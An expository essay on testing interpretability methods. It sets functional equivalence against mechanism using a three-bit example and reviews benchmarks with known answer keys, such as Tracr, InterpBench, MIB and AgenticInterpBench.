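# Testing interpretability methods against a model's input-output function

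## What does a recovery method recover, and what is a right answer?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what trained models compute and how. Developers design a neural network's training procedure, but the training sets the network's weights, often billions of numbers, and the network can work well without anyone understanding them. Some interpretability methods return a list of the inputs that mattered most. Others try to produce a more definite description, such as a program, a logical rule or a formula. A *recovery method* is a method of this second kind, which takes a system and returns a description of what the system computes, or of how it computes it.

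Recovery methods differ in what they start from. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs from trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) finds short programs that imitate individual attention heads, the parts of a transformer that set how much each position in a text draws on the others. The best programs overlapped with the observed attention patterns by up to 99%, and programs could replace up to 30–40% of the heads before question answering got worse. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) needs only a fixed set of labelled examples, which a language model uses to propose and check rules. In one run, on 100 examples of hundred-digit numbers, the model began with simple tests on the digits and ended with the Miller–Rabin test, a standard algorithm for deciding whether a number is prime.

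Although all of these methods return programs, they shouldn't all be graded the same way, because a program can reproduce a system's answers without describing the steps the system takes to reach them.

### One function, several implementations

A *function* pairs each input in a stated set, called the *domain*, with its output, regardless of how the output is produced.

A small case makes this concrete. Take three inputs, x1, x2 and x3, each either 0 or 1. XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when its two inputs differ, and AND gives 1 when both inputs are 1. The function (x1 XOR x2) AND x3, the *three-bit example* from here on, has a domain of only eight inputs, so it fits in a table:

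| x1 | x2 | x3 | output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An *implementation* is a particular table, program or network that computes a function. The table above is an implementation if a machine stores the eight answers and looks up the right row. Here are two more.

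Program A:

```
u = x1 XOR x2
output = u AND x3
```

Program B:

```
v = x1 AND x3
w = x2 AND x3
output = v XOR w
```

Running both programs on every input gives:

| x1 x2 x3 | A: u | A: output | B: v | B: w | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
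| 1 1 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two output columns agree on all eight rows, so the programs are *functionally equivalent*, but their intermediate values differ. On input 010, Program A has an intermediate value of 1 while all of Program B's are 0, and on 111 it is the other way round. No value in Program B matches u on every row. The lookup table has no intermediate values.

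One can also train a small neural network on the eight rows. In such a network each *hidden unit* takes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies a simple nonlinear rule to it, and an output unit combines the results. XOR is the classic problem that a network cannot solve without hidden units, as *Learning Internal Representations* (1986) explains. The three-bit example inherits the difficulty, because it reduces to XOR whenever x3 is 1. The training data fix what the output should be on each row and contain nothing about the hidden units. Two hidden units are enough, for instance with these weights:

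```
h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 + 2*x3 - 2)
h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 + 2*x3 - 3)
output = h1 - 2*h2
```

The weighted sum x1 + x2 + 2·x3 equals 3 on exactly the two rows where the output should be 1, and the two units together distinguish that value from the others. On input 111, h1 is 2 and h2 is 1. Neither unit matches u, v or w. A real training run might produce these weights or quite different ones, probably not whole numbers, and in either case nobody chose the intermediate values.

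### Fixing the domain and the output

Functional equivalence depends on the domain. If the domain contains only the four inputs where x3 is 1, x1 XOR x2 is a correct description of the three-bit example. On the full domain, it is wrong at 010 and 100.

For larger systems nobody can run through the whole domain. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, point out that the table grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and that agreement on a training sample guarantees nothing about inputs outside it. An image of 10 by 10 black-or-white pixels already needs 2^100 rows, or about 10^30. (They put this above the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is an exaggeration, but no one is going to check 10^30 rows.)

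A test must also specify what counts as an output. A language model produces a probability for every possible next word, and a test can compare two systems on those probabilities or only on the top answer. The choice can change which of two candidates looks better. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that a tiny shift in probability near a decision boundary flips the answer, while a larger shift elsewhere may leave it unchanged.

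A system's function is what it computes, which may differ from the task it was given. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, describe an example from earlier work on GPT-4, a 2023 language model. Asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, presumably because the number 30 appears more often in ordinary text. "It counts letters" is a poor description of GPT-4's function on that domain, because a good description would have to include the mistakes.

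### Mechanisms and circuits

A *mechanism* is the set of internal causal steps by which an implementation produces its outputs. In Program A, for example, holding u at 1 on input 111 changes the output from 0 to 1, so u has a causal effect on the output. The same experiment is impossible on Program B, which has no u.

Researchers usually describe a mechanism in a neural network as a *circuit*, a subset of the network's components and connections said to carry out a behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat a network as a graph of components with information flowing between them, and a circuit as a part of that graph. They warn that two models with identical input–output behaviour may compute in radically different ways, one through robust features and the other through brittle shortcuts. But a shortcut is brittle only if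 it fails on some input that matters, so their example mostly describes two models that agree on the inputs somebody happened to test. Programs A and B are a purer case, since they agree on every input and still differ internally.

Whether a program describes function or mechanism also depends on which system is being studied. An attention head has its own inputs and outputs, so a program that imitates the head describes the head's function, but it also describes one step of the whole network's mechanism.

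### What a method gets to see

Under *black-box access*, a method observes only the model's outputs. It either receives a fixed set of examples or chooses inputs, called *queries*, and observes the output for each.

Even with three bits, it matters whether a method can query the function or only receives examples. Suppose it receives seven of the eight rows of the truth table, and the missing row is 111. Then (x1 OR x2) AND x3 fits the examples as well as the true function, so no method can determine from them which is correct. A method that can make queries can resolve this by querying the function on 111.

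*Trace2ST* (2026) found this ambiguity in real programs. The method reconstructs control programs for industrial machinery from recordings of their inputs and outputs. A repeatability check used 30 fresh AI agents, three for each of ten programs. Twenty-nine runs matched the recording at the first check, and the other matched at the second. The agents' scores on separate probes still sometimes differed, by at most 0.09, but only where the recording left a branch of the program undetermined. In those cases the recording was compatible with more than one program, so the agents had not made a mistake about the evidence they had.

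*White-box access* means seeing or changing the model's internals as well: weights, activations (the values inside the network on a given input) or gradients (how sensitive the output is to each weight or activation). Testing whether such access helps requires holding the queries constant. *Pando* (2026) does this with language models fine-tuned to follow a *planted rule*, a known decision tree over ten named fields. Some of the agents trying to recover the rule also receive an interpretability tool's readings on the same queries. If those agents do better, the readings are the likely reason.

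### Output, algorithm, location

A test of a recovery method can check the method's description of what the system outputs, which algorithm it runs, or where in the network that algorithm is implemented. The description can be right about one of these and wrong about another.

Suppose the system under test runs Program A, and a method returns the text of Program B. That text describes the outputs perfectly but gets the algorithm wrong, because it lists two ANDs followed by an XOR where the system computes one XOR followed by one AND. A description can also get the algorithm right but the location wrong. If someone swaps the two hidden units of the small network above, along with their weights, the algorithm stays the same, but a claim that "the unit on the left computes h1" becomes false.

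The distinction resembles an older one from cognitive science. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed that one can study any information-processing system at three levels, which Ku and colleagues restate for language models:

- The *computational level* concerns the problem that the system solves and the ideal solution to it.
- The *algorithmic level* concerns the representations and processes that approximate the solution.
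- The *implementation level* concerns their physical realisation, which in a network means weights and units.

Marr's example was a cash register. It does arithmetic, and we can reason about arithmetic without opening the machine. For instance, the order of the items doesn't change the total.

Output, algorithm and location match Marr's levels fairly well, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explicitly equates the computational level with the input–output mapping. But Marr's top level also includes the purpose of a computation, which the eight rows of the three-bit example don't specify. His "implementation level" is also narrower than "implementation" when that word means a whole table, program or network. The number of levels has varied too. Marr and Poggio described four in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, with mechanism separate from hardware.

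Researchers also do not always draw the lines between Marr's levels in the same place. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that networks with different-looking circuits shared a more abstract algorithm. It placed that algorithm at the computational level, which one might expect to describe only the problem being solved. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) urges interpretability researchers to engage with Marr's levels when they design and discuss their studies. This seems sensible, since the levels are easy to confuse.

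White-box access alone does not show what algorithm a trained network implements. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) observes that, without some interpretation of the internals, one can only offer the forward pass (the full sequence of arithmetic from input to output) as the algorithm, which is correct but explains nothing.

### Why a test needs a known answer

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and check whether the hypotheses are correct. The check is often weak. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often validate interpretability methods by whether the results seem intuitively plausible.

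Plausibility is a poor guide to whether a short, tidy program is correct. The program (x1 OR x2) AND x3 is as readable as Program A, but it is wrong on one row in eight, and we can catch the error only by comparing that row with the correct one. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability methods must produce claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A known answer makes claims easier to falsify and lets us measure how often a method errs, which is hard to do on systems that nobody understands.

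How easy it is to get a known answer depends on the question. To find a system's outputs, one can run it, on every input if the domain is small. The algorithm inside Program A is known because somebody wrote it. The outputs of the network trained on the eight rows are also easy to check, but no one wrote its algorithm, and guessing it is risky. Sharkey and colleagues recall a small transformer that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face). People might do this with simple carries, but the network had learned a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

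A test of mechanism may therefore end up judging by outputs. Geng and colleagues wanted to know whether the usual scores for circuits identify the better of two candidates. They judged the candidates by how well each one reproduced the full model's answers on new prompts, and in most tasks they counted the model's mistakes as correct targets. They acknowledge that this measure allows for alternative circuits with the same behaviour and tests only one requirement of recovery. One could instead grade against a *canonical form*, a description that all functionally equivalent systems share. Many benchmarks do neither, and grade against the program or circuit that their designers had in mind.

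## How do benchmarks take their answers from an intended implementation?

A benchmark's *intended implementation* is the program or circuit that serves as its answer key. To get a network that matches it, designers can compile the program into weights, train a network on the program's outputs and assume that it learned the program, or train a network to reproduce both the program's outputs and its intermediate values. All three methods can produce a network with the right function, but they differ in how much they guarantee about the mechanism and in how closely the network resembles the models people want to understand.

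### Compiling a program into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, presented a compiler that turns programs into transformers. The programs are in RASP, a small language whose operations roughly match the parts of a transformer. One of their examples computes, at each position in a sequence, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x" (a token is a unit of text, here a single letter):

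```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input x a c x, the first line checks each token separately and gives 1, 0, 0, 1. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the `is_x` values over the selected positions, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr first represents the program as a graph with one node per operation and computes which values each node can take. It can do this because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum input length, so there are finitely many possible inputs. It then translates each node separately. An operation that acts on each position independently, such as `is_x`, becomes an *MLP* (multilayer perceptron), a small network that the transformer applies at each position. An operation that moves information between positions, such as the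 select–aggregate pair, becomes an attention head. Finally, Tracr arranges these blocks into layers so that each runs after its inputs are ready, and writes out the weights.

The blocks pass information through the *residual stream*, a list of numbers at each position that every layer can read from and add to. In the compiled model this list has 14 entries: twelve hold information about the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac_prevs`. The first MLP fills in `is_x`, and the second attention layer uses it to fill in `frac_prevs`. The other two layers do nothing and exist only because the architecture alternates attention and MLP layers.

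Compilation provides about as reliable an answer key as a benchmark can have, because it guarantees the mechanism, and therefore the function, apart from small approximation errors and any compiler bugs. If a method reports that the first MLP computes the fraction, we know it is wrong.

Compiled models are less realistic than trained ones. Most of their weights are zero and each variable has its own labelled place, which makes them far easier to read. Lindner and colleagues therefore recommend treating success on compiled models as a "minimum bar" for a method.

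Writing RASP programs is also slow. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 of them, together with their compiled transformers. Language models wrote some of the programs, and Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the rest by hand. They checked each program against an ordinary Python function on 1,000 inputs, then checked the compiled transformer against the program on the same inputs. GPT-4-turbo, one of the best models at the time, wrote only 57 of the 101 test programs correctly in RASP, but got 96% right in Python.

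Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that any method that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones, so failure on TracrBench is stronger evidence against a method than success is for it. Lindner and colleagues are less sure, because a method might rely on something that real models have and compiled ones lack. Their objection seems logically right to me, so failures also need to be interpreted carefully.

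One could try to make compiled models more realistic by compressing them. Lindner and colleagues squeezed the residual stream into fewer dimensions by training a single compression matrix while holding all other weights fixed. They trained the compressed model to match the original's outputs and its activations at every layer. The fraction program worked essentially as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A program for sorting numbers also kept almost perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs no longer matched the original's. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, was only about 0.8. The compiled model had used a separate dimension for each position a token could move to, whereas the compressed model seemed to store the position as a single number, so the answer key no longer described how the model sorted.

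### Training on outputs and assuming the rest

The sorting model diverged from its program even though the training penalised it for doing so. Ordinary training on a program's outputs has no such penalty.

Suppose that designers generate the eight rows of the three-bit example with Program A, train a network on them, and mark a recovery method wrong if it fails to find u. Program B generates the same eight rows, so nobody can tell from the training data which program produced them. Designers who build a network this way can be sure of its function on the inputs someone has checked, but they are guessing at its mechanism. The same is true of the planted decision trees in *Pando*, because fine-tuning teaches the model which answers to give but doesn't determine how it arrives at them.

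Some evaluations use a published human analysis of a model trained on ordinary text as the answer key, which makes the key an informed guess. The best-known case is *indirect object identification* (IOI) in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers worked out a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task by hand, and others then used that circuit to grade automatic methods.

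In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) examined this key on 10,000 prompts by replacing one component's activation at a time with its activation on another prompt. Replacing a component inside the circuit changed the model's answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for a component outside it, and some outside components mattered more than some inside ones. These averages exclude the first-layer MLP, which the original analysis had not studied. Replacing it changed the answer 99.9% of the time. A method that reports this MLP as important is surely right about GPT-2, but it gets no credit under this key.

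### Training the intermediate values as well

The replacement in that experiment is an *interchange intervention*. A system runs on one input, the *base*, but with some internal value set to what it would be on another input, the *source*. The output then shows what that internal value does.

For example, when Program A runs on the base 111 with u taken from the source 011, where u is 1, the output changes from 0 to 1, as before. If a network implements Program A, some part of it should play the role of u, and replacing that part's value on 111 with its value on 011 should also change the network's output from 0 to 1.

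The network with two hidden units from the previous section computes the three-bit function perfectly, so we can try the swap on it:

| Taken from 011 | h1 | h2 | Network's output | Program A's output with u swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 only | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| h2 only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neither unit behaves like u. Swapping both appears to work only because it copies the source's answer. With the base 110, where x3 is 0, Program A still outputs 0 after the swap, while the network outputs 1.

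*Interchange intervention training* (IIT), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, turns this test into a training objective. Designers decide which part of the network should correspond to which variable of the program. Each training step picks a base, a source and a variable, makes the same swap in the program and in the network, and adjusts the network's weights so that the two outputs agree.

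IIT never intervenes on nodes that the designers haven't assigned to the program, so it can miss their effects on the output. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes 3x + 2. Suppose the network has three nodes and only one is assigned to the program. That node could compute 3x + 2 while one of the others adds x to the output and the third subtracts it. The network would still give the right answers, and swapping the assigned node's value would have exactly the predicted effect, even though the other two nodes also affect the output.

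This matters for grading. If components outside the intended circuit contribute to the output, a method that reports them is right about the network and wrong according to the key. Gupta and colleagues therefore developed *strict interchange intervention training*, which combines three losses:

```
IIT loss        = Loss( IntInv(H, b, s, V),  IntInv(N, b, s, part(V)) )
strictness loss = Loss( y,  IntInv(N, b, s, W) )
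behaviour loss  = Loss( y,  N(b) )
```

H is the program, N the network, b the base input, s the source input, and y the correct output on b. V is a variable of the program, part(V) is the part of the network assigned to it, and W is a part assigned to no variable. IntInv is the output after the swap. The IIT loss makes the assigned parts behave like the program's variables. The strictness loss penalises the network whenever swapping an unassigned part changes the answer. The behaviour loss is the ordinary training loss on outputs.

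For later models, they also swapped several randomly chosen unassigned parts at the same time. Without this, a network can learn backup behaviour, where one unassigned part takes over when training disturbs another.

The resulting benchmark, InterpBench, contains 86 small transformers. Of these, 85 come from RASP programs, including 59 from TracrBench, and one implements a simplified IOI circuit. Training for each of the 16 main models continued until the network passed every swap of both assigned and unassigned parts on a validation set.

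This training guarantees that, on the sampled inputs, the model computes the right function and whole heads and MLPs play their assigned roles under interchange interventions. That is a much stronger guarantee than training on outputs provides, but a weaker one than a compiler provides. The training does not constrain what happens inside a head, so a head can perform its role in more than one way. The strictness loss also allows unassigned parts to make a constant contribution.

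The results were less clear when Gupta and colleagues replaced the activations of all components outside the circuit with their averages at once. Accuracy then ranged from 63% to 100% in the 14 classification tasks. In the fraction task, it fell to zero when answers had to be within 0.05 of the correct value. It was 84% when errors of up to 0.25 were allowed, but that is a generous margin for a number between 0 and 1. Replacing so many activations together can push any network into states it never normally enters, so these drops don't prove that the circuits are wrong. They do suggest that a circuit should be called "known" only with respect to the kind of intervention used in training.

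### Grading discovery methods

Circuits are straightforward to grade against an answer key. A discovery method gives each connection, or *edge*, an importance score, and the circuit includes the edges that score above a threshold. At each threshold, one can count the true and false edges in the circuit. The usual summary over all thresholds is the AUROC, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen true edge scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect method gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5 on average.

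In 2024, Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on the 16 main models:

- ACDC removes edges one by one and keeps those whose removal changes the output enough.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates such effects from gradients, which is much faster.
- EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) smooths the estimate by averaging several gradients.
- Subnetwork probing learns which components it can switch off without harming performance, and the fifth method does the same for edges.

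ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing on components (p ≈ 0.0004), although an earlier comparison on a few tasks had found little difference between them. It also beat plain EAP by a wide margin. Its advantage over edge-based probing was statistically significant but tiny: a randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen edge-based probing score only about 54% of the time. There was no statistically significant difference between ACDC and EAP-IG.

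Gupta and colleagues point out that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to 100% accuracy on the swaps. This could explain why plain EAP and subnetwork probing, which depend on gradients, did badly. If so, part of the ranking reflects how the benchmark's designers trained the models, and might not carry over to networks not trained this way.

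By other measures the models look fairly natural. On the fraction task, the weights in one layer were distributed much more like those of an ordinarily trained network than the compiled model's weights were (a KL divergence of 0.16 against 6.87, where 0 means identical). Plain IIT gave a slightly closer match, at 0.12, but the difference is too small to support much of a conclusion.

The researcher Zach Furman has argued that you don't know whether a realistically trained model learned the algorithm you expected, but if you force it to learn a particular algorithm, the training method or the algorithm itself may be unrealistic. He still considers tests with a ground truth very valuable, but concludes that researchers cannot simply chase a higher score on InterpBench, as they might on a capabilities benchmark, and skip the usual scientific checks. The same trade-off applies to compiled models,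 which have the most certain answer key and the least realistic networks.

### MIB: one known circuit among many tasks

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) combines forced and natural models in one benchmark. It has four tasks: IOI, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, simple multiple-choice questions, and grade-school science questions from the ARC dataset. It applies them to four existing language models, from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Only a fifth model, which Mueller and colleagues trained on IOI in the style of InterpBench, has a known circuit for any of the tasks.

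For the fifth model they report AUROC over edges. For the others they use *faithfulness*, which measures how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside the circuit takes its values from a different input:

```
faithfulness = ( m(circuit) − m(nothing) ) / ( m(full model) − m(nothing) )
```

Here m measures how strongly the model prefers one answer over another, and "nothing" is the model with every component replaced. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit's preference matches the full model's. One of MIB's two summary scores, the *circuit–model distance*, is the average gap between faithfulness and 1 over circuits of many sizes, so lower is better. This score is computed without comparing the circuit to an intended one, so it doesn't show whether the two match.

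The two kinds of score can favour different methods:

| Method | Known IOI circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 on IOI: distance (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 on IOI: distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

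Exact edge patching measures the effect of each edge directly, while EAP estimates it. Exact patching has the best score on GPT-2 but does worse than a random circuit on the model with the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples, because it is slow, and that measuring edges one at a time can miss their joint effects. Information flow routes, a method that makes no interventions, scores about as well as EAP against the known circuit but is barely better than random at reproducing Qwen's behaviour. Because these are different networks, and only one has a known circuit, the results aren't enough to decide which score to trust. They do show that a method can do well on one score and badly on the other.

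MIB's other track tests whether a method can find a particular variable inside a model. Here too, someone has to supply the intended algorithm. For addition, Mueller and colleagues hypothesise that models "carry the one", as children learn to do at school. They test this with interchange interventions. In one example, the base is 17 + 25, which has a carry of 1, and the source is 30 + 47, which has a carry of 0. If the method has found the carry variable, replacing its value in the base with its value from the source should change the model's answer from 42 to 32.

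Distributed alignment search, which learns the directions in a model's activations that best play a given variable's role, was the strongest method overall. At its best layers, it matched the predicted answers 84% to 99% of the time for the variables in the science questions. For the carry variable in addition problems, it reached only 35% in Gemma 2 and 65% in Llama 3.1. Because the mechanism these models use to add is unknown, the score doesn't show whether the method failed to find the carry variable or the models add in a way that doesn't use one.

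MIB has since become the basis for a public competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the most effective approaches on the circuit track combined several methods or filtered out components whose effect on the model was unstable. On the variable track, methods that could learn nonlinear features improved substantially on earlier ones. Entrants could raise their scores on both tracks, although most of the circuit scores measure faithfulness and the variable scores depend on the hypothesised algorithms.

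### AgenticInterpBench: explaining a circuit

The most recent of these benchmarks, AgenticInterpBench, tests the step after circuit discovery. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, give an AI agent a circuit and ask what each component does. They use 84 RASP-based models from InterpBench, with 163 components in total, and leave out IOI because an agent might remember the published answer.

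The answer key comes from the source code of the RASP program. InterpBench records which component corresponds to which variable in the program, so an annotator can look up the variable and describe it. In the fraction program, the first MLP corresponds to `is_x` and is labeled "indicator". An attention head in the next layer corresponds to `frac_prevs` and is labeled "aggregator". The other labels are "mapper" (transforms one input), "combiner" (merges several) and "router" (moves content between positions). Each component also has a short written description.

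The agent, HyVE, observes a component's activations, proposes a hypothesis, tests it with an intervention, and tries again if the test fails. On the first MLP of the fraction model, it found that the activations for "x" differed sharply from those for other letters, which looked nearly alike. Swapping the activation for "x" with that for another letter had 97% of the expected effect. At least in this case, the trained component's behavior seems to match the answer key.

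Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. Two of the four, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also graded the written answers, and the lower grade counted:

| Model | Correct component labels | Quality of component descriptions (0–1) | Correct descriptions of the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
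| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

The label scores are less impressive than they look because many labels can be guessed from the component's type. Three of the labels apply only to MLPs and two only to attention heads. Answering "mapper" for every MLP and "aggregator" for every head would get 104 of the 163 components right, or 64%, without running any experiments. The written descriptions are harder to guess, and the best model scored only 0.59 on them.

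A separate trial used a ten-component arithmetic circuit in Llama 3, a naturally trained model. Because this circuit has no source code, the researchers had to base the answer key on their own interventions. Human raters accepted eight of Claude's ten descriptions, six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini's. Gemini had been the best at describing whole tasks on the main benchmark, but in this trial it often treated signals that correlated with the answer as causes of it.

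Describing the whole task is a different skill, because the agent also receives five input-output examples. HyVE's instructions tell it to trust the examples if they conflict with what it found inside the model. Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 31 of the tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both. Both scored about 77% on describing the task. But Claude Code made a causal intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model.

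## Why does an intended implementation not settle the mechanism?

When an agent works out a task from a few examples, as Claude Code did in four cases, it learns something about the function. But it can't tell from the examples which program computes that function, because many programs fit them equally well. A benchmark that uses one of those programs as its answer key can go wrong in two ways, depending on how its designers built the network.

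A network trained only on a program's outputs may compute them by a different mechanism, so the program may be the wrong answer key for an interpretability method. Compiling the program into the weights makes the answer key correct, but a method with only black-box access cannot be expected to find it.

### When the key is false

The three-bit example, (x1 XOR x2) AND x3, is small enough to write out a network for each of its two programs. These two networks have the same layout, with room for three units in the first hidden layer and two in the second:

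```
Network A
a1 = max(0, x1 - x2)
a2 = max(0, x2 - x1)
a3 = max(0, x3)
c1 = max(0, a1 + a2 + a3 - 1)
output = c1

Network B
v  = max(0, x1 + x3 - 1)
w  = max(0, x2 + x3 - 1)
c1 = max(0, v - w)
c2 = max(0, w - v)
output = c1 + c2
```

Network A follows Program A: a1 + a2 equals u, which is x1 XOR x2, and c1 combines it with x3. Network B follows Program B: v and w are the two ANDs, and the second layer takes their XOR. (Each network leaves one unit unused.)

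Both networks get all eight rows exactly right, so training on those rows could end at either one, or at something else entirely.

Suppose the designers use Program A as the answer key. A recovery method can return either program, and the network may have learned either, so there are four possible results:

| Network follows | Method returns | Function correct? | Mechanism correct? | Grade under key A |
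|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | Program A | yes | yes | right |
| Program A | Program B | yes | no | wrong |
| Program B | Program A | yes | no | right |
| Program B | Program B | yes | yes | wrong |

If the network has learned Program B, a method that correctly describes every step gets no credit, while one that names a variable the network doesn't have gets full credit.

If the network follows Program A, graders can fairly mark Program B wrong when the question is about the mechanism. But if the question is what function the network computes, Program B is a correct answer, and graders who use Program A as the answer key will still mark it wrong.

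### When the key is true but out of reach

Suppose the designers compile both programs, so that each network comes with a correct description of its mechanism. A black-box method can query each network any number of times.

The method starts with the same information about both networks, so its first query is the same for both. The networks return the same output, so its second query is also the same, and so on. After any number of queries, the method has the same record for both networks and therefore returns the same description. If the method makes random choices, the probability of each possible description is the same for both networks.

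Let p be the probability that it returns Program A and q the probability that it returns Program B. Then:

```
chance of a right answer on the network compiled from A = p
chance of a right answer on the network compiled from B = q
p + q <= 1, so the average over the two networks is at most 1/2
```

With k equivalent programs as keys, no method can average more than 1/k, even after seeing the whole truth table.

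A method can still score well if it selects programs by the same criteria as the benchmark's designers. Program A has two operations and Program B has three, so a method that selects the shorter program will return A for both networks. If the designers also prefer short programs, the method would get nearly full marks on their benchmark, but the score would partly measure how closely its selection criterion matches their preference.

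*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu et al., 2026) proves a more general version for noisy systems. It defines a claim's *information distance* as how much evidence each trial gives, with the best choice of trials, for distinguishing the system from the nearest system for which the claim is false. If this distance is zero, a procedure that wrongly asserts the claim at most 5% of the time can rightly assert it at most 5% of the time, however many trials it runs. If the distance is D > 0, a procedure with error rate α that is sure to eventually assert the claim needs at least log(1/α)/D trials on average.

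One clear example is a pair of four-unit systems. Information loops between the units in one and flows one way along a chain in the other. At a delay of two time steps, both have the same probability of each output for each input, so the information distance is zero for an observer who only sets the input and reads the output at that delay. But their integrated information, a measure of how far a system's parts work as a whole, is 0.28 bits for the loop and zero for the chain. Recording one internal unit is enough to distinguish them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, while recording all four units takes about four trials.

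White-box access can also leave the mechanism ambiguous. In the same kind of looped network, if one unit is not recorded, systems whose integrated information differs by up to 1.13 bits can produce identical one-step recordings. Intervening on the unrecorded unit can remove this ambiguity.

### How different are networks that do the same task?

Evidence from small networks suggests that training on the same outputs does not reliably produce the same mechanism. If it did, a false key would be possible but rare.

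The best-known case is modular addition, which means adding two numbers a and b on a clock face with n hours. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer performs this addition, and later that year Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found a second algorithm in similar networks. Zhong and colleagues called the first algorithm the Clock and the second the Pizza.

Both place each number on a circle, at an angle of w times the number, where w is a whole multiple of 2π/n. The Clock algorithm adds the two angles, which it can do by multiplying coordinates:

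```
cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) - sin(wa) sin(wb)
```

The Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two points. The line from the centre through the midpoint gives the half-angle w(a + b)/2, up to a half turn, and the network can work out the answer from that. But the midpoint gets closer to the centre as a and b get closer to opposite sides of the circle, so the signal becomes weaker. In idealised form, the scores that the two algorithms give to a candidate answer c are:

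```
Clock:  cos(w(a + b - c))
Pizza:  |cos(w(a - b)/2)| * cos(w(a + b - c))
```

A network uses several values of w at once, so when the signal is weak for one value, it is usually stronger for another. Both algorithms can therefore give the right answer every time. Small changes to the architecture or starting weights could change which algorithm a network learned, and some networks ran both in parallel.

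The two give the same top answers, but their scores differ because the Pizza score depends on the difference between a and b. A black-box method could therefore tell them apart if it has access to the scores for every candidate answer, but not if it has access only to the top answer.

These also may not be two separate mechanisms, since both may be versions of the more abstract algorithm that the 2025 work on modular addition proposed. If the key specifies how the network combines the two angles, a correct description of a Pizza network would be marked wrong, but a more abstract key might fit both. Designers therefore have to choose how detailed the key should be, because training a network on sums doesn't determine this.

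He and colleagues measured how much mechanisms vary when the architecture, task and accuracy are the same. They trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running state. Each network had six hidden units and read six bits, reporting after each bit whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

He and colleagues then looked for the smallest group of hidden units that carries the odd-or-even information. They ran the network on three bits, replaced the values of some hidden units with the values those units would have after a different three bits, and then ran it on three more. If the chosen units carry the information, the final answer should fit the replacement bits followed by the last three. The network has only six hidden units, so they tested every group on all 512 combinations of bits.

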